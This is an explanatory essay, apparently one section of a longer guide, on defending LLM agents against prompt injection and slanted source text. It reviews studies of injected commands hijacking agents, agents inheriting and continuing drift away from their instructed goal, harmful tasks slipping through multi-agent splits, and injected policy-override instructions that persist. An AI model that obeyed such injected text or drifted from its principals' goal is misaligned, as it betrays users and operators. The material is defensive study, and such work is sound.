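A model sometimes has to make a judgement using facts from a source it shouldn't read in full. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this, built to defend against prompt injection. Before the main agent calls a tool, it declares the fields it needs and the type of each, such as a name and an email address as text. A separate worker, which can't see the user's request or the main agent's history, then reads the tool's output and fills in the fields. The main agent never receives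 the raw output.

Declaring the fields first matters because a hostile page can't then persuade the agent to ask for more. The separation also prevents a page from staying in the main context through every later step. On tasks with four tool calls and no defence, injected commands succeeded in 60.5 per cent of cases when they arrived with the first call, 15.4 per cent with the second and none with the fourth. (An early command also has more steps left in which to be carried out, so persistence may not explain the whole difference.)

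The separation alone reduced the success rate of a standard set of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7 to 2.2 per cent. But these figures measure hijacked actions, not shifts in ratings.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that text fields may still carry an attacker's content. The main agent checks only that the worker has returned a valid data object, so a slanted sentence passes as easily as a neutral one. For the traffic agent, a field called "summary" would let most of the campaign page's slant through. A field for the estimated annual cost would let through much less, although the reader might pick the highest of several estimates.

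Restricting each field to a short list of values further limits the page's influence. If the reader can return only three results, and nothing else in the context depends on the page, the page can produce at most three different distributions of ratings, but these can still be far apart. If the three values were "for the charge", "against it" and "neutral", the field would pass on the opinion that the operator wanted to keep out.

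### Content filters

A content filter is the weakest form of exclusion, because whether a text gets through depends on its content. A page can't influence the judgement if the filter blocks it and leaves no trace of the block, but a page the filter misses enters the context with its full effect.

Someone who writes a page can revise it until it passes a filter. Unlike a filter for injected commands, a filter for one-sided argument would have to assess slant, and its errors could favour one side. The masking test by Geng and colleagues suggested that removing only the offending passages may not be enough either.

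### What exclusion costs

The first drawback of exclusion is lost evidence. If the campaign page includes a sound estimate that nobody else has published, a rating that excludes the page will be less well informed. Wen and colleagues measured a related loss by counting how many ordinary tasks GPT-4o-mini completed under different defences.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
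|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| ProtectAI, a content filter | 40.6% | 6.8% |
| PIGuard, a content filter | 43.3% | 0.9% |
| Separate reader alone | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Separate reader with checks and repairs | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL, strict separation | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| IsolateGPT, strict separation | 6.3% | 0.0% |

CaMeL and IsolateGPT stopped every attack but made the agent much less useful. The complete version of the separate reader avoided this loss. It checks a worker's tool calls that could have side effects, and when it rejects one, it removes instruction-like text from the source and tries again. Its developers ran the comparison on one small model, so the losses could differ elsewhere.

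An agent also can't answer questions about a text it has never received. If the official asks what opponents of the charge say, the agent can't answer from the context that produced the rating. It can answer from a separate context that includes the page, as long as that answer doesn't affect the rating.

Splitting a task between contexts can also leave every model with too little information to detect a problem. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o harmful browser tasks. A single agent completed 10 per cent of them, while a system in which a coordinator divided the work between two specialists completed 38 per cent, probably because each specialist's instructions looked harmless on their own. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent under any division of roles. Giving agents a shared memory made some systems safer and others less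 safe. These tests involved malicious users, but a model that rates the charge from a handful of extracted fields may likewise fail to detect that an important consideration is missing.

The most easily overlooked drawback of exclusion is that readers can't see what was removed. An official who reads a report based on four sources can't tell that the harness removed a fifth. The operator can keep a list of excluded material and show it to the official, provided the judging model doesn't receive it. The operator should also write the exclusion rule before seeing the sources and test it on mirrored pages, because a rule that removes a page ridiculing the charge but keeps one ridiculing the buses introduces bias.

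Finally, Christian and Mazor note that consulting a blinded copy takes more computation and makes the user wait longer for an answer.

### Whether to exclude, instruct or separate

The right choice depends on whether the text should affect the judgement at all, and whether someone can separate the useful part from the rest.

| Situation | What to do | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The text should have no effect, and a fixed rule can identify it, as with an applicant's race | Exclude it by source or field | Other fields may reveal the same information |
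| The user wants a summary of the text or a check of its claims | Leave the text in and tell the model to examine it critically. Make any independent rating in a context without it | The summary may be slanted |
| The source has useful facts mixed with advocacy | Read it in one context, extract fixed fields, and judge in another | The reader may select facts that favour one side |
| The text makes an argument that the user wants the agent to weigh | Keep it, add good sources for the other side, and tell the model to assess them all | The agent may give the argument too much or too little weight |
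| A small shift would do no harm, or the operator can't change the harness | Instruct the model and measure the drift that remains | The instruction may also change ratings made without the text |
| Nobody has decided what may count as evidence | Agree on the criteria before removing anything | Until then, any exclusion imposes the operator's own view |

The campaign page belongs in the third row because it has a few figures among the ridicule. Zheng and colleagues proposed the design in that row but had not tested it. The blinded copies come close to a test of it, but they hid a person's race, gender or side in a dispute, which the researchers could remove cleanly. The separate reader in *AGENTSYS* extracts fields from untrusted pages, but its tests measured hijacked actions, not changes in stance.

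A direct test would compare the traffic agent's ratings without the page, with the page in its context, and with only the fields a separate reader extracted from the page. Like tests of instructions, this one would also need a page with a sound cost estimate, to check whether the extraction removes evidence along with the slant.

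## Removing what the content left behind

An operator often learns about an unwanted page only after the agent has read it and kept working. Deleting the page then leaves the text derived from it in place, and sometimes other traces too. If the harness deletes the campaign page an hour after the traffic agent opened it, the page's influence could remain in several places.

| Where influence can remain | Example |
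|---|---|
| Rationale | A note explaining why the charge deserves a provisional 54 |
| Summary | A condensed version of the conversation that calls the charge "controversial" |
| Memory entry | A stored line, "Residents dislike the charge", which a later session loads |
| The agent's own earlier answers | The provisional 54, which the agent may try to stay consistent with |
| Trajectory handed to another agent | The log of searches and notes that a second agent uses to draft the budget |
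| Saved settings and completed actions | A list of preferred sources, or a meeting already booked with the bus operator |

### A judgement passed down a chain

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) measured how much influence survives when later agents never see the original text. They used 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns, in which voters decided whether to remove 31 legislators and one mayor from office.

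Three agents judged each case in turn. All of them received the same official evidence, which consisted of Wikipedia pages and the officials' Facebook posts. Each gave a stance from −3 (strongly against the recall) to +3 (strongly for it), a confidence level and a short reason, and passed these to the next agent. Only the first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of which favoured recall. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash filled the three positions in nine arrangements, three of which used the same model for every agent.

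The researchers rescaled the stances to run from −1 to +1 and compared each chain with a matched chain in which nobody saw the comments.

| Agent | Read the comments? | Shift towards recall |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | +0.171 |
| Second | No | +0.105 |
| Third | No | +0.078 |

One step on the original seven-point scale equals 0.33 here, so the shift started at about half a step and ended at about a quarter. It fell by 54 per cent over two handoffs, but the third agent still leaned towards comments it had never seen or been told about.

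In another condition, all three agents read the comments. The second and third agents then shifted towards recall by an average of 0.032 more than the 0.091 they shifted without the comments. Keeping the comments from them therefore removed only about a quarter of the shift.

The conditions favoured recovery, since every agent had the full official evidence and was told that the earlier judgement was "for reference only" and that it should form its own. Still, when the inherited stance differed from the one a model gave on the evidence alone, the model kept the inherited stance 58 per cent of the time. On average, it moved about a quarter of the way back to its own. Models kept a stance from another copy of themselves more often (76 per cent) than one from a different model (53 per cent). A second opinion from the same model may therefore be a weaker check, although chains that used one model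 throughout did not show significantly more drift.

### The reason carries more than the number

Hsu and colleagues also varied what each agent passed on. When agents passed on everything, the later agents' stances drifted 0.097 from those they gave on the evidence alone. Passing on only the stance and confidence reduced this drift to 0.021, and passing on only the reason reduced it to 0.067.

These figures measure drift from each model's evidence-only stance, because the shortened handoffs had no matched chains without comments. The two methods nearly agree for the full handoff (0.097 and 0.091), but they might not for the shortened ones. A reason can also reveal the stance in words, so the result doesn't show whether the arguments or the wording had the effect. It does suggest that an operator who has to retain some of an exposed agent's output should prefer a number to a paragraph. But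 the number is still derived text, and without the reason the next agent can't tell whether it rests on good evidence.

An auditor who read the exposed agent's reasons and deleted only those that repeated a claim from the comments would leave most of the influence in place. A judge model classified 95.1 per cent of the reasons as restating no such claim, yet the runs with those reasons still moved by +0.147. The published averages imply that the runs that did restate a claim moved by roughly +0.64, but these were so rare that the other runs account for about 82 per cent of the total shift.

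Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments worked through tone rather than argument, because the reasons became more negative in 28 of the 32 cases. But a reason for removing an official will tend to sound more critical than a reason for keeping one, so the tone may have followed from the change in stance. The judge also ignored any point that the agent could have drawn from the official evidence, so it would have missed any cases where the comments led the agent to give more weight to damaging facts it already had.

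Hsu and colleagues list several limits. They ran each condition with one random seed, on one political topic, in one language, with chains of three agents. The stances are the models' own reports, and no human checked the judge model's labels. Gemini's shift was not significant by itself. Comments against recall moved the first agent by only −0.066, which was also not significant, although the effect on the later agents was. The two sets of comments were selected differently, so their effect sizes are not comparable. The study also did not test an attacker who writes comments to survive a handoff, or measure how much accuracy a chain loses and how much time it adds.

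### Which kinds of influence last

How long content influences a model seems to depend on the kind of content. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, injected four kinds of content into conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, added unrelated turns, and retested the model at intervals, with ten runs per test.

| Injected content | Runs affected at the start | Runs affected after ten turns |
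|---|---|---|
| A preference, such as always recommending Python | 10 | 10 |
| An instruction that overrides a policy | 10 | 10 |
| A persona or style of signing off | 9 | 1 |
| A false fact that contradicts common knowledge | 0 | 0 |

A result of 10 out of 10 runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 72 per cent. GPT-4o-mini corrected false facts, as Llama did, but two Qwen2.5 coding models kept repeating them. Wang suggests that a model can check a false fact against what it learned in training, but has nothing to check a preference against. A rating of a congestion charge is closer to a preference in this respect.

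Wang describes adding turns after the injection but not deleting it, so the test probably shows that time alone does not remove the injection's influence, not that the influence survives deletion. In a separate comparison of remedies, a hard reset lowered measured drift by about a third, from 0.101 to 0.067. That comparison had only nine trials per remedy, and some of the remaining drift may be ordinary variation.

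A reset can fail if it clears the conversation but not the saved settings around it. In Wang's illustration, one agent registers a tool for cleaning up data and sets a preferred date format. A second agent later calls the tool by name, expecting another format, and gets its analysis wrong, but the log shows only a successful tool call.

Influence can also grow as it passes between agents. In a four-stage pipeline Wang tested, the share of contaminated outputs rose from 40 to 75 per cent, whereas the shift in the Taiwan chains shrank. The two studies injected different content and measured different things. Their results may also differ partly because every agent in the Taiwan chains could return to the full evidence, while an agent in a pipeline may have little except the previous agent's output.

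### Taking over another agent's work

An agent that inherits a whole transcript receives the earlier agent's actions as well as its conclusions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied how this inheritance affects goal drift, which, unlike stance drift, is movement away from the objective in an agent's instructions. Their agents managed a simulated hedge fund and were instructed to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to protect the environment.

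Working alone, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the other models a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

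GPT-5.1 was also the only model to recover consistently in a longer test, where the transcript contained a planned change of goal. Most other models invested new money correctly but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Deleting the transcript would not have fixed this, because the portfolio would still have held the stocks the earlier agent chose.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents ordered a queue of patients. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable leftover drift in one handover test, and only it and the standard Gemini model failed to recover fully in the other. Menon and colleagues used just five runs per emergency-room test. In the first stock-trading test, all the models inherited the same GPT-4o-mini transcript. Handing over a second transcript, in which GPT-4o-mini had kept to its goal, would show how much of the problem comes from inheriting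 any long history.

Another of their tests comes closer to deleting the original text. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal, but left the model's earlier messages in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet usually switched when it reasoned first. So for some models, a record of their own past behaviour can preserve the effect of an instruction that has been removed.

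### Leaving out the model's earlier messages

If earlier messages can preserve an influence, the obvious remedy is to remove them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested whether this makes responses worse in real conversations between people and chatbots. In one, a user received code for a data-analysis method called UMAP, then asked for code for another method, t-SNE. When its earlier reply was in the context, the model copied a UMAP-specific setting into the new code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

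A judge model compared the answers four models gave when they saw the full conversation with those they gave when they saw shortened versions. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the replies in full. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality just modestly, partly because 36.4 per cent of users' later messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation.

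*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports larger gains on tasks where the user reveals the requirements over several messages. On 107 database tasks, a small GPT-5.4 model solved 56.1 per cent with the whole conversation in context and 69.2 per cent without its own earlier messages. It solved 75.7 per cent when a separate model rebuilt the task description from the user's messages and the harness restarted the conversation from that description.

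Faithful summaries of the conversation did not produce the same gain. They gave 53.3 per cent in one run and 47.7 per cent in a repeat, both below the result with the full conversation. The summariser was instructed to preserve content, not to look for mistakes, and it flagged no errors in 340 summaries. A summary can therefore shorten a conversation without removing the contamination.

Asking another model to review the history has a similar weakness. When the reviewer rebuilding the task description could also see the assistant's messages, accuracy fell from 80 to 40 per cent on mathematics and from 53 to 11 per cent on code, no better than with no reviewer. These were single trials with about 20 questions each. Telling the reviewer to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap. In Wang's experiments, a check by a separate model call that did not share the contaminated context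 reduced contamination by 20 to 79 per cent, although that call still had to read the answer it was checking.

To find which passages were harmful, the researchers reran the last step of 30 conversations with and without each of 111 passages that the assistant had written. Most passages made little difference, and a minority caused the harm. The rebuilding method could not identify that minority. It removed every harmful passage by discarding nearly everything, including all the useful passages, so its gains came from starting again rather than from selective deletion.

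Discarding everything fails when the deleted messages contain information that exists nowhere else. In a test with simulated telephone-company support calls, three models completed between 68 and 79 per cent of tasks with the full history and none without their earlier messages. Those messages had contained the results of diagnostic checks, so the models repeated the checks until they ran out of steps.

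All these tests measured accuracy or answer quality. They support removing earlier messages when they contain mistakes, but none measured whether removal returns a stance to its baseline.

### Screening what goes into memory

Memory entries need particular care because they outlast the session that produced them. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes checking each fact before storing it. A model rates how strongly the available source material supports the fact on a scale from 0 to 1. It does this five times, and the system stores the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7.

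One test of screening facts before storage used two sets of real conversations, with one false version for every true fact. Without screening, half of the stored facts were false. Screening with Qwen2.5-32B reduced that to 34.1 per cent in the first set and 36.7 per cent in the second. In the first set, it also rejected 42 per cent of the true facts, often because the conversation only implied them. In the second, it rejected only 7 per cent of the true facts, but the published rates imply that more than half of the false ones got through.

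The test was favourable to the gate in one respect, because memory already held the correct facts for comparison. The gate also does not check for slant. If the traffic agent stores "The charge would punish ordinary drivers", the gate should approve the sentence because the campaign page fully supports it. That support shows that the agent reported the page accurately, not that the page should influence the rating.

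Memory entries are easier to clean up later if the system stores each one with a list of the sources that were in the context when the model wrote it. An operator can then delete every entry written after the campaign page entered the context, without judging which ones sound slanted. Hsu and colleagues similarly recommend preserving the origin of information and marking which parts of a handoff rest on sources.

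### A clean-up procedure

None of these studies tests a complete clean-up from start to finish, but together they support the following procedure.

1. Find the first exposure. The operator searches the logged prompts for the earliest one that contains the text or anything derived from it. That may be a search extract or a memory entry from an earlier session. If the log is incomplete, the operator should start from the last point known to be clean.

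2. Discard everything that any exposed model wrote after that point. This includes plans, summaries, memory entries and provisional ratings, as well as the sentence in which the agent disowned the page. The operator also has to trace copies sent to other agents, and clear saved settings and stored computation. The user's later messages need checking too, because the official may have written "Since residents dislike the charge, concentrate on the buses" after reading a contaminated draft.

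3. Rebuild the context from clean sources. The new context starts from the original request and the material the agent had before the exposure. The harness repeats any searches the task still needs, using queries that the exposed agent did not choose, and fetches tool results again. If the task needs a summary, a model that has read neither the page nor the discarded text should write it.

4. Rerun the judgement in the new context, without showing the model its old rating. If the agent has already acted on the old rating, the operator has to reverse those actions separately or record that they still stand.

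5. Compare the new judgement with a matched baseline, using the paired protocol described earlier.

Comparing the cleaned result only with the contaminated one would show that the rating had changed, but not whether it had returned to its baseline. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Condition | Average rating of the charge |
|---|---|
| Never exposed to the page | 61 |
| Page in the context | 54 |
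| Page deleted, agent's notes kept | 57 |
| Context rebuilt from before the exposure | 61 |

Deleting the page raises the rating by 3 points, which might look like success, but 4 of the original 7 points of drift remain.

If the operator can restore a context saved before the exposure and continue with the page blocked, the new run is effectively a baseline run. As long as it meets the formal conditions for exclusion, the comparison is mainly a way to catch a route the operator missed. But if the operator keeps anything written after the exposure, the comparison becomes the main evidence that the clean-up worked.

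### When a partial clean-up is enough

A partial clean-up has little advantage for the traffic rating, because running the task again takes a few minutes of computation. It is easier to justify when starting again would destroy something the operator can't recover. For example, a support agent may have restarted a customer's line, or an interviewer may have collected answers that people would not give the same way twice. In such cases, the operator can keep the record of what happened and discard the agent's interpretation of it.

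The operator should keep material that is as close to raw data as possible. Exact tool outputs are safer than notes about them, and a few fixed values checked against the original source are safer than a paragraph. Even exact outputs may reflect the page's influence if the exposed agent chose what to look up. The operator shouldn't keep a rationale on the disputed question just because it sounds neutral, since most of the shifted reasons in the Taiwan study repeated nothing from the comments.

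A partial clean-up can also be reasonable when the decision matters little or when the remaining drift passes an equivalence test. That test has to include the material the operator plans to keep. A result for one set of notes is weak evidence about another, because the agent may have recorded more of the page's slant in some runs than in others.

In the report, the operator should identify the first exposure, list what they removed and kept, and explain why each kept item was necessary. They should give the average rating in the unexposed, exposed and cleaned conditions, with an interval for the remaining drift. For example, an operator might write: "We deleted the campaign page and all text written after step 12, but kept two traffic counts that we could not collect again. The agent had requested both after reading the page. In repeated tests, the cleaned ratings averaged 0.5 points below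 the baseline, with a 90% interval from −1.8 to 0.8." If the operator has not run those tests, they should state that the page is gone but its remaining influence is unknown.
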